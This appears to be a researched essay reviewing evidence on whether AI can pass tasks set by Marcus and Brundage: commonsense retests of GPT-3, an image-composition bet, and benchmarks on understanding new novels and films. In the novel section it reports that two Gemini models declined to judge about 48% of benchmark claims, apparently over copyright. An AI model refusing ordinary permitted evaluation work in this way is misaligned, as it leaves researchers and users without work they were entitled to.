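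One weakness of these retests is that they covered only questions the earlier model had got wrong. A model that picks its words partly at random will get some of those right on a second try even if nothing about it has changed. Marcus and Davis (2020) reduced this problem in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* by running every example with the randomness turned off. A fair comparison would also rerun the questions that the old model got right, to see whether the new one gets any of them wrong.

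### Did OpenAI patch the answers?

*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes experiments by the economist Gary Smith, who suspected that the improvement was fake. In January 2022, he asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. It answered yes twice, no once, and once that it depended on whether he had a TV. In March, he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times. He then tried new questions, and some answers improved overnight. Asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 first replied that there was no definitive answer, and a day later it chose the match. But when Smith asked about a box or a match, the reply was noncommittal again.

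Smith had read that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data, and he concluded that they were correcting answers by hand. He later said he had been mistaken. The contractors had helped produce a dataset that OpenAI used to train the model further, and a company spokesperson denied that OpenAI employed people to edit generated answers. A reader of the blog offered a simpler explanation for the overnight changes, which was that the model's answers varied at random. The reader asked the campfire question several times in a row and got different answers, including that either a match or a bat would do.

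Smith retracted the claim about secret editors, but a better version of the objection doesn't depend on it. Published questions are prone to contamination, and developers can write many similar examples to fix a known weakness. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus accepted in 2022 that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

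One way to test the patching objection is to ask new questions of the same kind. Alexander said he had tried a similar example alongside each original and found no sign of cheating, but he did not publish those examples. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) reports running new questions on GPT-3 in May and June 2022. Apart from some acceptable replies about cows, he says, all the answers he posted were clearly wrong. He had selected somewhat for failure, leaving out about ten runs of one story that GPT-3 got right, but he said the failures still represented most of his experiments. By mid-2022, then, GPT-3 had improved on the published questions but still failed many unpublished ones. Patching could explain this, but so could a general improvement that left the model unreliable.

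### The bear and the table

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a stronger claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people who use it. The octopus can't give useful help when the other person asks how to fend off an angry bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and its replies were useless. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, later tried the prompt on GPT-3 and got some practical suggestions.

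Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a plainer example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text. Users later asked ChatGPT the question, and it answered correctly.

That answer is stronger evidence against LeCun than the cookie answers are against Marcus. Marcus said that the models were unreliable, and an unreliable model can still get many questions right, whereas LeCun said that something was impossible. His example had been public for months by then, so the model could conceivably have memorized it, but his premise was doubtful anyway. Few writers state that objects move with a table, but many describe drinks on a tray or luggage on a cart, and a model could infer the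 rule from those.

### The bet on five odd pictures

Alexander's retests grew out of an argument about pictures. He had been trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and it kept mixing up the parts. One attempt at a woman with a raven on her shoulder came out as half woman, half raven. What DALL-E 2 lacked was compositionality, the ability to build a whole out of parts in the right relations to each other. Alexander guessed that slightly better models would fix most of this within months. A reader called Vitor thought it would take a model of the world that such systems didn't have, and in June 2022 they bet $100 on these five scenes:

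- in stained glass, a library where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth;
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat;
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail;
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox in lipstick;
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral who is holding a red basketball.

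On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would get ten attempts at each scene. Alexander would win if at least three of the scenes had at least one picture that was correct in every detail. Branwen would settle any disagreement.

The terms were more generous to the AI than they sound. If the attempts were independent, a model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 10), and about a 77% chance of managing at least three scenes out of five. Vitor realized soon after making the bet that counting only the best picture made it too easy for the AI, but he didn't try to back out.

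DALL-E 2 got none of the five prompts right. In September 2022 Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Google's Imagen had succeeded with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Because Imagen wouldn't draw people, he had replaced them with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, but many of his readers didn't.

To settle the matter, Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of the company's workers judge the pictures. Nine of them approved the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama, because some thought the bell looked like a globe or doubted that it was attached to the tail. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Chen also showed workers pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or lipstick. Hiding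 the prompts is a good way to judge such pictures, since people who know what a picture is supposed to show tend to see it. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

Surge AI tried again in January 2024 with five raters. DALL-E 3 succeeded with nine of its ten pictures of the cat and two of its ten pictures of the farmer, but it never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth. Midjourney, a rival model, failed on all 50 of its pictures. The forecasters at Metaculus' *AI Image Model Bet in 2023* (2022) had given a 90% chance of a win that satisfied Chen by the end of 2023. They may have overestimated the models and also underestimated how strictly he would judge.

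By late 2024, the result depended on who judged the images. The forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model, Imagen 3, four out of five, counting only the raven image as a failure. Alexander gave it three out of five because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Either score would have won the bet, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet continue for its remaining months.

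On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first try, so the bet's generous terms made no difference. Branwen agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* also describes a request that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. Alexander had asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a specified headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth.

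### What happened with new pictures

Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* the day after Alexander published his account of the win. He conceded that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years and that developers can train a model on any known problem. He asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times running. In one picture the person had both arms and the bear had two heads. Marcus found half a dozen such failures in under an hour.

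The model did handle some new prompts, though. Marcus himself found that it could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. One of Alexander's readers altered two examples that Marcus had used in 2022, and ChatGPT correctly drew both a stack of colored blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. These successes make it unlikely that the model had only memorized the five scenes in the bet, but they don't rule out heavy training on similar scenes.

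Marcus's stage scene was new, but it was also harder than the scenes in the bet. It has five figures in a fixed order, and several have the wrong number of body parts. GPT-4o's failure could mean that it had learned only the published kind of scene, or that it had a general ability that failed as scenes got more complicated. Alexander favored the second explanation, and compared the model to a person who hears a long description once and has to keep it all in mind. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to write new scenes that people rate as no harder than the old ones, and test the model on both sets many times.

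A bad picture can also come from poor drawing rather than poor understanding. The reader who tried the blocks also asked ChatGPT for a picture of a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20, and it made many errors. Image models tend to set clocks to 10:10. When the reader asked instead for code that would draw a watch, ChatGPT at least moved the hands away from 10:10, and Claude, Anthropic's model, got the time roughly right.

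All of these tests date from mid-2025 or earlier, so they don't show what the image models of late 2026 can do. Marcus predicted that failures of this kind would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He didn't define "easy", but one possible definition, based on his own search, is that a person given an hour with the best model could find six prompts that a teenager would agree it got wrong.

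### GAIA

A larger set of easy questions avoids some of these difficulties. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), including LeCun, published *GAIA*, a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants. One question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Each question has one short answer that a program can mark, but finding it may take several steps of searching the web, reading files or looking at images. The researchers kept the answers to 300 questions private, which makes memorization harder.

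People got 92% of the questions right, while GPT-4, with plug-ins that let it use outside tools, got about 15%. By 2025 the best systems answered most of them correctly. Much of that gain came from better harnesses, the software that connects a model to tools, as well as better models. For example, a model can't look up a clinical trial unless its harness lets it open web pages.

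## Can AI read a new novel and answer questions about it?

To pass the novel task, a system must reliably answer questions about the plot, characters and motives of a new mainstream novel without having read any reviews of it. Marcus and Brundage want the answers to go beyond the literal text, but only "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people".

Take this invented passage:

> When she heard her father's van, Ines pushed the letter from the university under the fruit bowl. "Any post?" he asked. "Just bills," she said. That morning he had repainted the sign above the shop, which now read Moreno & Daughter.

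"Where did Ines put the letter?" is a literal question, which a reader can answer by searching for the word "letter". "Why did she lie about the post?" is an inferential question, because no sentence in the passage states the answer. Most readers would say that her father expects her to join the family business and that she can't yet bring herself to tell him she may leave. In a full-length novel, a reader might also have to connect two distant scenes, such as the father repainting the sign in chapter 2 and the letter arriving in chapter 19.

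### How a model takes in a whole book

A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues collected 67 books, nearly all of them recent fiction, averaging about 98,600 words, or 127,000 tokens. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists a window of 8,000 tokens for the standard GPT-4 of June 2023, which is enough for a chapter or two. By February 2024, Google had a model with a million-token window, enough for almost eight books of that average length. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered windows of the same size by March 2026.

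A model can accept a long text and still use it badly, as Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context*. As a model generates an answer, it gives different weights, known as attention, to the tokens in its input. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind says that more attention to one token means less for the others, so irrelevant text can hurt the answer, according to The Decoder. Karpinska and colleagues saw this effect with collections of short stories, where Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 percentage points worse when given the whole collection than when given only the relevant story. *NovelHopQA* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the evidence was in the middle of a long input.

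Developers often check how well a model handles long inputs by hiding an unrelated sentence in a long document and asking the model to find it. This is a poor test of reading because an unrelated sentence stands out, while novelists usually want their clues to blend in. Chroma, a company that sells search software for AI systems, notes that models typically do well on the test and that people have therefore come to see long inputs as a largely solved problem. GPT-4 Turbo found the hidden sentence every time in texts of 128,000 tokens, but it got only 40.2% of the items right in Karpinska and colleagues' test on novels.

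Another method avoids long inputs by using a retrieval system, which searches the book for passages that resemble the question and shows the model only those. This takes little computation and works well for facts that appear in one place, but it can miss a pattern that develops across the book. In *Reading Between the Chapters*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) give an example from Anna Sewell's *Black Beauty*. The horse Ginger coughs in three widely separated chapters, and the cough comes to represent her decline. When they asked their first retrieval system which cough recurs and what it means, it found six passages, all from the wrong chapters, and gave an answer about Jerry, a different character.

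### Old novels and the study-notes shortcut

Early tests avoided the problem of length by using summaries. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017) introduced a set of questions that people had written from summaries of books and film scripts. A system could answer from the summary or from the full story, but full stories were then "intractable for existing neural models", so later researchers tended to use the summaries. *Multi-style Generative Reading Comprehension* (2019), like earlier studies, used the summaries, which averaged 659 words, and the answers averaged fewer than five. One sample question was who Mark Hunter is, and the expected answer was that he is a high school student in Phoenix.

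Summaries make the task too easy because their writers have already picked out the events that matter and often stated the characters' motives. A summary of the passage about Ines might say that she hides a university letter from her father because he wants her to run the shop, which would make the question about her lie a literal one. Giving the system the full text solves only part of the problem. Questions written from a summary can only cover what the summary covers, and a model trained on a similar summary may be able to answer them without the book.

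The scoring was also crude. Programs compared the words of each answer with those of a reference answer, although two good answers can use very different words. Sumit and colleagues measured this on their own questions about novels, using a scale where identical answers score 1. Their system's answers averaged 0.16 against the references, but pairs of correct reference answers averaged only 0.20 against each other.

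NovelQA, a later benchmark, uses full novels that average more than 200,000 tokens. According to *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), experts wrote its 2,305 questions about 89 novels by hand. Some questions concern a single detail, and others require several steps. They cover plot, character, setting, relationships, meaning and how many times something happens. Early models did worse when the evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens, even if it was at the end of the book.

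Karpinska and colleagues criticize NovelQA on two grounds. Many of its multi-step questions only require counting, such as how many times a character called Bran jumped off and ran. More seriously, the novels are publicly available online, so models have probably seen them in training, along with summaries and articles about them. This contamination is especially helpful to a model because it includes inferences other people have already made. A model trained on thousands of student essays about Jane Austen could explain why Anne Elliot broke off her engagement in *Persuasion* without reading a page of the novel.

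Changing the names is not enough to prevent this. Another benchmark, ∞Bench, uses novels with the main names replaced, but when Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered texts, it recognized the originals and identified what had changed. Models also rely on memory when they can search the book. In a sample run in *MEMENTO* (2026), an AI agent searches a novel for where a man called Josiah travels after his health improves. In its notes, the agent identifies the book as *Beyond the Rocks* but attributes it to Marie Corelli instead of Elinor Glyn, and it suggests searching for Montmartre or Spain "from memory".

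A retrieval experiment from November 2026 gives another reason to suspect that models answer some questions from what they already know about the novels. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) reports a run on NovelQA in which a Claude model saw well under 1% of each novel per question. It still scored above the 49.2% scored by InternLM2-20b, an older open model, though below the leading models that read the whole book. Some of Claude's score could have come from prior knowledge, but the retrieval may also have found the right passages for many questions, and the multiple-choice format allows good guesses. The result alone can't separate these explanations.

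Researchers keep using old novels partly because, as *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) explains, novels are among the few long, well-written texts that are freely accessible. One way to make an old book a harder test is to ask questions that no study guide covers. *PRELUDE* (2025) invents past lives for characters in well-known novels and asks whether each one fits the original story. In one of them, Faria, from *The Count of Monte Cristo*, joins the Jesuits and goes to Goa. The human annotators rejected it, noting that Faria never shows any expertise in medicine or toxicology in the novel. A model that has memorized the plot might still have to work that out. *PRELUDE* concludes that the task needs deeper reasoning over long texts than the methods of mid-2025 could offer.

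### Tests on new fiction

New novels have few study notes for a model to draw on, but someone has to read the books to check the model's work. *FABLES* (2024) reduced this work by recruiting people who had already read recent novels. They judged whether the claims in AI-written summaries were faithful, meaning true of the book, and the study also looked at what the summaries left out. This is close to what Marcus wants, since a model summarizing a new novel has to get the plot right without help. However, the model can avoid a mistake about a difficult scene by not mentioning it.

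*Reading Subtext* (2024) went further and used unpublished short stories, so no model could have seen a review of them. The writers judged the models' output. The models of the time could follow a long narrative and analyze its themes, but they struggled with specifics and did not reliably interpret subtext or the narrator's voice. The question about Ines tests understanding of subtext. The stories were far shorter than novels, so length alone does not explain the difficulty.

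The most thorough test on new books is NoCha, short for "a novel challenge". Karpinska and colleagues used the same method to recruit 23 annotators, who wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics. Each pair has one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character. A model gets the full book and one claim at a time, and must explain its reasoning before answering "true" or "false".

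An example on the NoCha website comes from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy novel. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She can't because the "key" is really a cure for a kind of poisoning, and a reader has to understand this to judge the claims.

A model earns credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Flipping a coin would get half of the individual claims right but only a quarter of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5). Always answering "true" would also get half of the claims right, but none of the pairs. The table shows how this rule affected some of the models.

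| Respondent | True claims right | False claims right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flipper | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always answers "true" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| Gemma-10M (simplified prompt) | 77.5% | 18.7% | 7.5% |

Gemma-10M, a small open model, correctly labeled as many true claims as GPT-4o, the best model in the study. But it correctly labeled fewer than one in five of the false claims, which suggests that it tended to answer "true" regardless of the claim. This tendency was visible in its pair score. All the open models that Karpinska and colleagues tested scored below random guessing.

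To see how well people do, the researchers hired readers who had also read the books to check 152 single claims. The readers agreed with 148 of the labels, or 97.4%. GPT-4o's 55.8% is for pairs of claims, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o got about 77% of single claims right, and the readers would have got about 95% of pairs right if each of their errors had been in a different pair. The readers did much better on either measure, even though GPT-4o had the whole text available when it answered.

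The gap was widest when a question depended on the whole book. Karpinska and colleagues had annotators sort 121 pairs by how much of the book a reader needs to judge them. The six commercial models together got 59.8% right when a sentence or two was enough, 47.6% when it took a longer passage and 41.6% when it took the whole book. The models also did better on historical novels (56.4%) than on contemporary ones (46.8%) or speculative fiction (38.8%). Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on general knowledge when a story is set in the real world, but that this helps less when the author has invented the world and its rules. They acknowledge other possible causes, such as differences in how hard the claims were.

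Some of the errors came from failing to infer what the text implied. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, the ghost Clover plays music to cheer up her granddaughter and tries to protect her from an evil spirit, so most readers would infer that Clover is benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim that described her as benevolent, on the ground that the text does not explicitly say she is entirely benevolent.

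Models also gave faulty explanations for some correct answers. Three of the researchers checked models' explanations for correct answers about books the researchers had read. They found mistakes in 16.9% of the explanations from Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% from GPT-4o and 65.9% from Gemini Flash 1.5. GPT-4o once correctly rejected a claim about Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound* but quoted a sentence that isn't in the novel. Marcus's task requires answers in words, so these models were further from passing it than their NoCha scores suggest.

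### Results from 2025 and 2026

The NoCha scores are for models from mid-2024, and newer models soon did much better on similar material. Fiction.liveBench uses stories from Fiction.live, a website where writers share and discuss their work. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories, and answering them requires keeping track of the order of events, inferring things the text only implies and working out what the characters think. Each story comes in several lengths, and the shorter versions keep the key details, so comparing results across lengths shows how much the extra text lowers scores.

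The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 was the first model to score 100% at 128,000 tokens, about the length of an average novel, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. At 192,000 tokens, o3's accuracy dropped sharply, but a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%. These results are impressive because the questions require inference. However, the benchmark has few questions, and its stories come from a public website, so some of the stories and readers' comments on them may have been in the models' training data.

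The high scores did not carry over to other long texts. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, gave models about 100,000 tokens of documents and asked questions that required combining information from several places. The same o3 came first with only 69%. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 leading models on whole novels, which averaged more than 250,000 tokens in English, and found that most still struggled at that length, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. Models did much better with the full book than with retrieved passages. However, an automated process created the *SagaScale* questions using sources such as Wikipedia pages about the novels, which are a kind of study notes.

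The best evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from Sumit and colleagues, whose *Black Beauty* example is one of 1,853 questions about 14 old novels and story collections. Answering each one requires connecting at least two parts of the book, typically about half its length apart. Some questions are about an early detail that matters later, and others are about why the author put one episode before another. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the questions and an answer to each, and GPT-5.7 Sol wrote a second answer without seeing the first. GPT-6 Astra then graded both answers out of 100 for accuracy, completeness and how well they connected the parts, without knowing which model had written which. Both models averaged 91.4.

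That is a high score for inferential questions about whole books, but the researchers were producing reference answers, not testing the models, and the conditions were easy. Claude Opus 5.5 could see the relevant passages when it wrote each question, and GPT-5.7 Sol had both the book and a list of the chapters it needed. Much of the difficulty in reading a novel is noticing that a scene in chapter 24 is related to one in chapter 16. Another AI model graded the answers, no people answered the questions for comparison, and books such as *Black Beauty* and *Little Women* have plenty of study notes. The result makes it likely that current models can explain how distant scenes are connected once they know which scenes to compare. It is much weaker evidence that they would find those scenes in a book nobody has discussed.

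Only the test of the cheap retrieval system used human graders. Ten annotators gave its final version an average of 6.5 out of 10 on 191 questions that the first version had got wrong. Small models also remain weak. In *Beyond Linear Context* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters scored 53.85% on 234 questions about detective novels, using the best of nine ways of feeding it the story. These scores are little evidence of how well the strongest systems do, but they show that the ability depends heavily on the model and on how it receives the book.

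Other studies examine what models write about novels. *Attention Flows* (2026) finds that AI summaries differ systematically from human ones in style and in how they relate to the concepts in the novel. A different emphasis is not necessarily a mistake, since human readers may also disagree about what matters. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can spot invented events in summaries of texts of up to 100,000 tokens. Current models still found this difficult, so it is risky to rely on one model to check another's account of a new novel without human readers. Better procedures help somewhat. In *Think Before you Write* (2026), one model reasoned through questions about a character before another wrote the description, which made the descriptions more faithful and informative on two sets of books.

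### How much of the task can AI do?

Length is no longer a serious obstacle. The leading models can read almost any novel at once, and on some tests they answer questions well at that length. They can probably answer literal questions about the plot too, although a model that gets nearly every detail right may still miss one in the middle of a long book.

Questions about character and motive are harder to assess. In 2024 models often failed them, both on novels and on unpublished short stories. The scores on Fiction.liveBench and the 91.4 average on old novels suggest a large improvement since then. A real improvement should also appear on books without study notes, but there seems to be no published test of the strongest models of late 2026 on novels that came out after their training. The studies that best met the requirement that the text be new to the model were done with older models,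 and those of newer models relied on old books.

Cost is not a good excuse for this gap. Karpinska and colleagues paid annotators $3 to $5 for each pair of claims. At that rate, 15 pairs on each of 20 new novels would cost $900 to $1,500, plus the cost of running the models. The organizers of such a test would have to choose books published after each model's training data ends and switch off web search so that the models couldn't look up reviews. They should probably also avoid sequels, because readers have already discussed the characters online. They would also need to decide how to handle refusals. Two Gemini models declined to judge about 48% of the NoCha claims they received, probably because the books were under copyright.

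The word "reliably" is the hardest part of the task to define. If errors are independent, a system that answers 90.6% of questions correctly, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on Fiction.liveBench, would have about a 14% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The NoCha readers, at 97.4%, would have about a 59% chance. Even attentive readers make mistakes, so a fair standard would compare the system with people who have read the same novel and answered the same questions.

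In September 2026, Marcus said that no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks. That is hard to confirm or refute for this task, because nobody has shown a success under his conditions, but the failures on record are from models that are two years old. The bet also counts systems that nobody has yet tried on the task, so the judges may have to commission a test themselves.

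## Can AI watch a new film and explain what happens?

The film task has more parts than the novel task. Marcus and Brundage require the system to follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarize the film without spoilers or made-up details, and explain the characters' motivations and conflicts and how these change.

A system that understands novels could still miss much of a film. A novelist can write that a woman distrusts her brother, while a film may show it only by having her move her bag when he sits down.

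### How a model watches a film

A feature film usually has 24 frames per second, so a 112-minute film contains about 160,000. Multimodal models normally receive a small sample of these frames, which software picks at regular intervals and converts into tokens. The model processes the tokens together with the question. Some models also process the soundtrack. Others get the dialogue as subtitles, without the music or the tone of voice.

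The gaps between frames can be long. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave some models 256 frames per film, or one every 26 seconds for a 112-minute film. If a character takes three seconds to slip a letter into a coat, the chance that a frame shows it is about 11%. *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) used one frame every five seconds, which raises the chance to 60%. Even if a frame catches the action, it may not show whether the letter is going into the coat or coming out.

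Models often answer more accurately when given more frames of a video. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks, 30 of which had videos averaging at least five minutes. On 18 of those 30, accuracy rose by at least five percentage points with more frames, and on nine it was still rising at 600 frames. Bamman and colleagues found gains of at most 3.6 points between 64 and 256 frames, perhaps because even 256 frames leave out most of a film.

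Another approach is to turn the film into text. One model describes each clip of about a minute, and a model then answers questions from the descriptions. In Bamman and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.9% this way and 61.1% with the full video, a difference within the margin of error. Letting a model search the film for relevant moments generally worked less well, both in that test and in Shaar and colleagues' experiments. But tools raised Claude Opus 5's score by about 20 points on especially hard questions that Song and colleagues selected, so results depend heavily on the model and its harness.

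### Tests on long videos

MovieQA, an early benchmark on films, appeared in 2016. Shaar and colleagues note that most film and television benchmarks since then have been multiple-choice, and a model can sometimes find the answer by eliminating the other options. Some later benchmarks, such as HourVideo and InfiniBench, relied on automatically generated questions. Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues warn in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) that such questions may focus on details that hardly matter to the story. According to Epoch AI, the popular Video-MME benchmark uses videos of up to an hour, which is shorter than most feature films.

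Song and colleagues audited 115 of these benchmarks and found that on 35 of them, models that saw no frames were nearly as accurate as a model that saw the video. When they shuffled the frames on 51 benchmarks, the models typically kept 96% of their accuracy. A plot twist depends on the order in which the audience learns things, so a test that a model can pass with the frames shuffled doesn't show whether the model followed a twist. The audit covered only multiple-choice benchmarks that don't require sound.

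*Video-MME-v2* (2026) presents a successor to the Video-MME benchmark that makes guessing less useful. The new benchmark has 800 videos, most of them published in 2025 or later. Each video has four related questions, with eight possible answers per question. Some sets of questions follow the steps of an inference. If a character fakes his death, for example, the model must identify the apparent signs of his death, then the details that don't fit, then the purpose of the deception, and then draw the right conclusion. The model gets no credit for correct answers after its first mistake.

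People scored 90.7 out of 100 on this benchmark, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 49.4. On the questions that require complex reasoning, including those on plot twists and social behavior, people scored 87.9 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.6. Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring. The gap is smaller when questions are counted individually, with people getting 94.9% right and Gemini 3 Pro 66.1%. The videos average about ten minutes, and the researchers excluded classic films to reduce the chance that models had seen the material in training, so these scores are only indirect evidence about feature films.

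Zaranis and colleagues did use whole films, 53 older ones with few online reviews. Their 26 annotators wrote 868 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about events that viewers would remember without rewatching the film. As in NoCha, the test on recent novels, a model gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. People who watched each film and answered from memory got 84.1% of the pairs right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.8%, and GPT-4o got 49.8%.

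Bamman and colleagues chose 61 popular Hollywood films from 1963 or earlier and wrote multiple-choice questions about plot, character, symbolism and other aspects of storytelling. Gemini 3 Flash got 61.1% right with the full video and sound. People got 82.0% on a sample of ten films, though they were co-authors of the study and could go back to the film to check their answers. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on *Video-MME-v2*, so a stronger model might well come closer to the human score.

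Contamination is a serious problem with well-known films, because models may answer questions about them from memory. When Bamman and colleagues gave three leading models only the title and year of each film, the models answered about 40% of the original questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then removed 151 of their 779 questions to bring accuracy down to about the level of guessing. They also cite Zaranis and colleagues, who found that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 66.3% of individual claims correctly from the title and date alone. It did no better with silent frames from the films (64.4%). Some of those correct judgments may have come from guessing which claims sounded plausible rather than from memory.

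*SF20K Competition 2025* (2026) describes a contest in which AI systems had to answer 979 open-ended questions about 95 amateur short films, which averaged 12 minutes. Using amateur films instead of famous ones makes memorization much less likely, but their short length removes most of the difficulty of following a two-hour story.

### The transcript shortcut

Characters in mainstream films talk a lot, so a language model can follow much of the plot from a transcript. Three of the studies removed either the pictures or the dialogue to measure how much the dialogue helps.

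| Study and model | Dialogue only | Pictures only | Both | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaranis and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro: pairs of claims right | 58.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% | 84.1% |
| Bamman and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash: questions right | 48.1% | 39.3% | 61.1% | 82.0% |
| Shaar and colleagues, Qwen3.6: required points included in the answer | 14.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% | Not measured |

The scoring rules differ, so only the figures within a row are comparable. In every row, the model did better with dialogue alone than with pictures alone. On one test, adding pictures to the dialogue raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only about five points and GPT-4o's by one. The gain was about 13 points in the other two studies, but Gemini 3 Flash was also given the soundtrack, so tone of voice and music may account for some of its gain.

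Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Zaranis and colleagues asked about the main events of the story, which the characters tend to discuss aloud. Bamman and colleagues also asked about details that a transcript is unlikely to reveal, such as which character smokes and where the camera is when someone enters a room.

Zaranis and colleagues found that most models did better when given frames from the relevant scene than when given frames from the whole film. So the models could use the relevant frames but had trouble finding them. Better search tools might fix some of this problem even if the models got no better at interpreting scenes.

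A film with almost no dialogue is a harder test, because its transcript is nearly empty. *Flow*, a 2024 animated film about a cat in a flood, has no dialogue, yet audiences can follow it. Muting an ordinary film is not an equivalent test, because its director expected the audience to hear the dialogue and people would also miss a lot without it. None of the three studies measured how well people do with pictures alone. Bamman and colleagues left out silent-era films, and the other two groups used films with subtitles.

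Marcus and Brundage ask only for mainstream films, most of which have plenty of dialogue. A system that is weak at interpreting pictures could therefore do fairly well on their task unless the judges include a film or some scenes without speech.

### Motives and changes of mind

Shaar and colleagues' study comes closest to testing what Marcus and Brundage want to know about characters. It has 6,327 questions about 94 films released in 2023 or later, and models must answer in their own words. One question about *Deadpool & Wolverine* (2024) is how Logan's trust in Wade has changed since Wade recruited him. To answer fully, a model has to combine several scenes. Wade promises Logan that an agency can repair his ruined world and later admits that he isn't sure it can. Much later, Logan sees the agency decline to rewrite his past.

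Each question comes with a list of points that a complete answer must include. Qwen3.6, an openly available model, included 27.9% of them when given frames and subtitles, and 47.2% when given the full screenplay. The best model, Qwen3.8, included 50.9% with the screenplay. The models left out about half of the points even when they didn't have to interpret pictures.

Scores fell more on some types of question than others when a model watched a film instead of reading it. Shaar and colleagues combined completeness and accuracy into a score from 0 to 1. On questions about how one character's view of another changes, Qwen3.6 scored 0.49 with the screenplay and 0.33 with frames and subtitles. On questions about the chain of events that leads a character to believe something, its score fell from 0.55 to 0.20.

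These low scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. A viewer who said Logan stopped trusting Wade after learning the promise was empty would have understood the story, but might still have left out some required points. The questions are also imperfect. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them from the screenplays, and two people who checked a sample of 150 agreed to keep only 83.3%.

More importantly, Shaar and colleagues tested only open models. On the hard questions that Song and colleagues selected from 76 benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 beat every open model by more than 37 percentage points when given the same input. The best systems of late 2026 may therefore do much better on questions about motives than Qwen3.6 did, but the available film studies don't show how much better.

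### Knowing when to laugh

Research on humor in video has mostly used short clips. *Can Language Models Laugh at YouTube Short-form Videos?* (2023) tested whether language models could explain the humor in YouTube videos from written descriptions of the pictures, speech and sound. GPT-3.5's explanations worsened as much without the visual descriptions as without the speech. The visual descriptions helped most with slapstick, clowning and visual gags.

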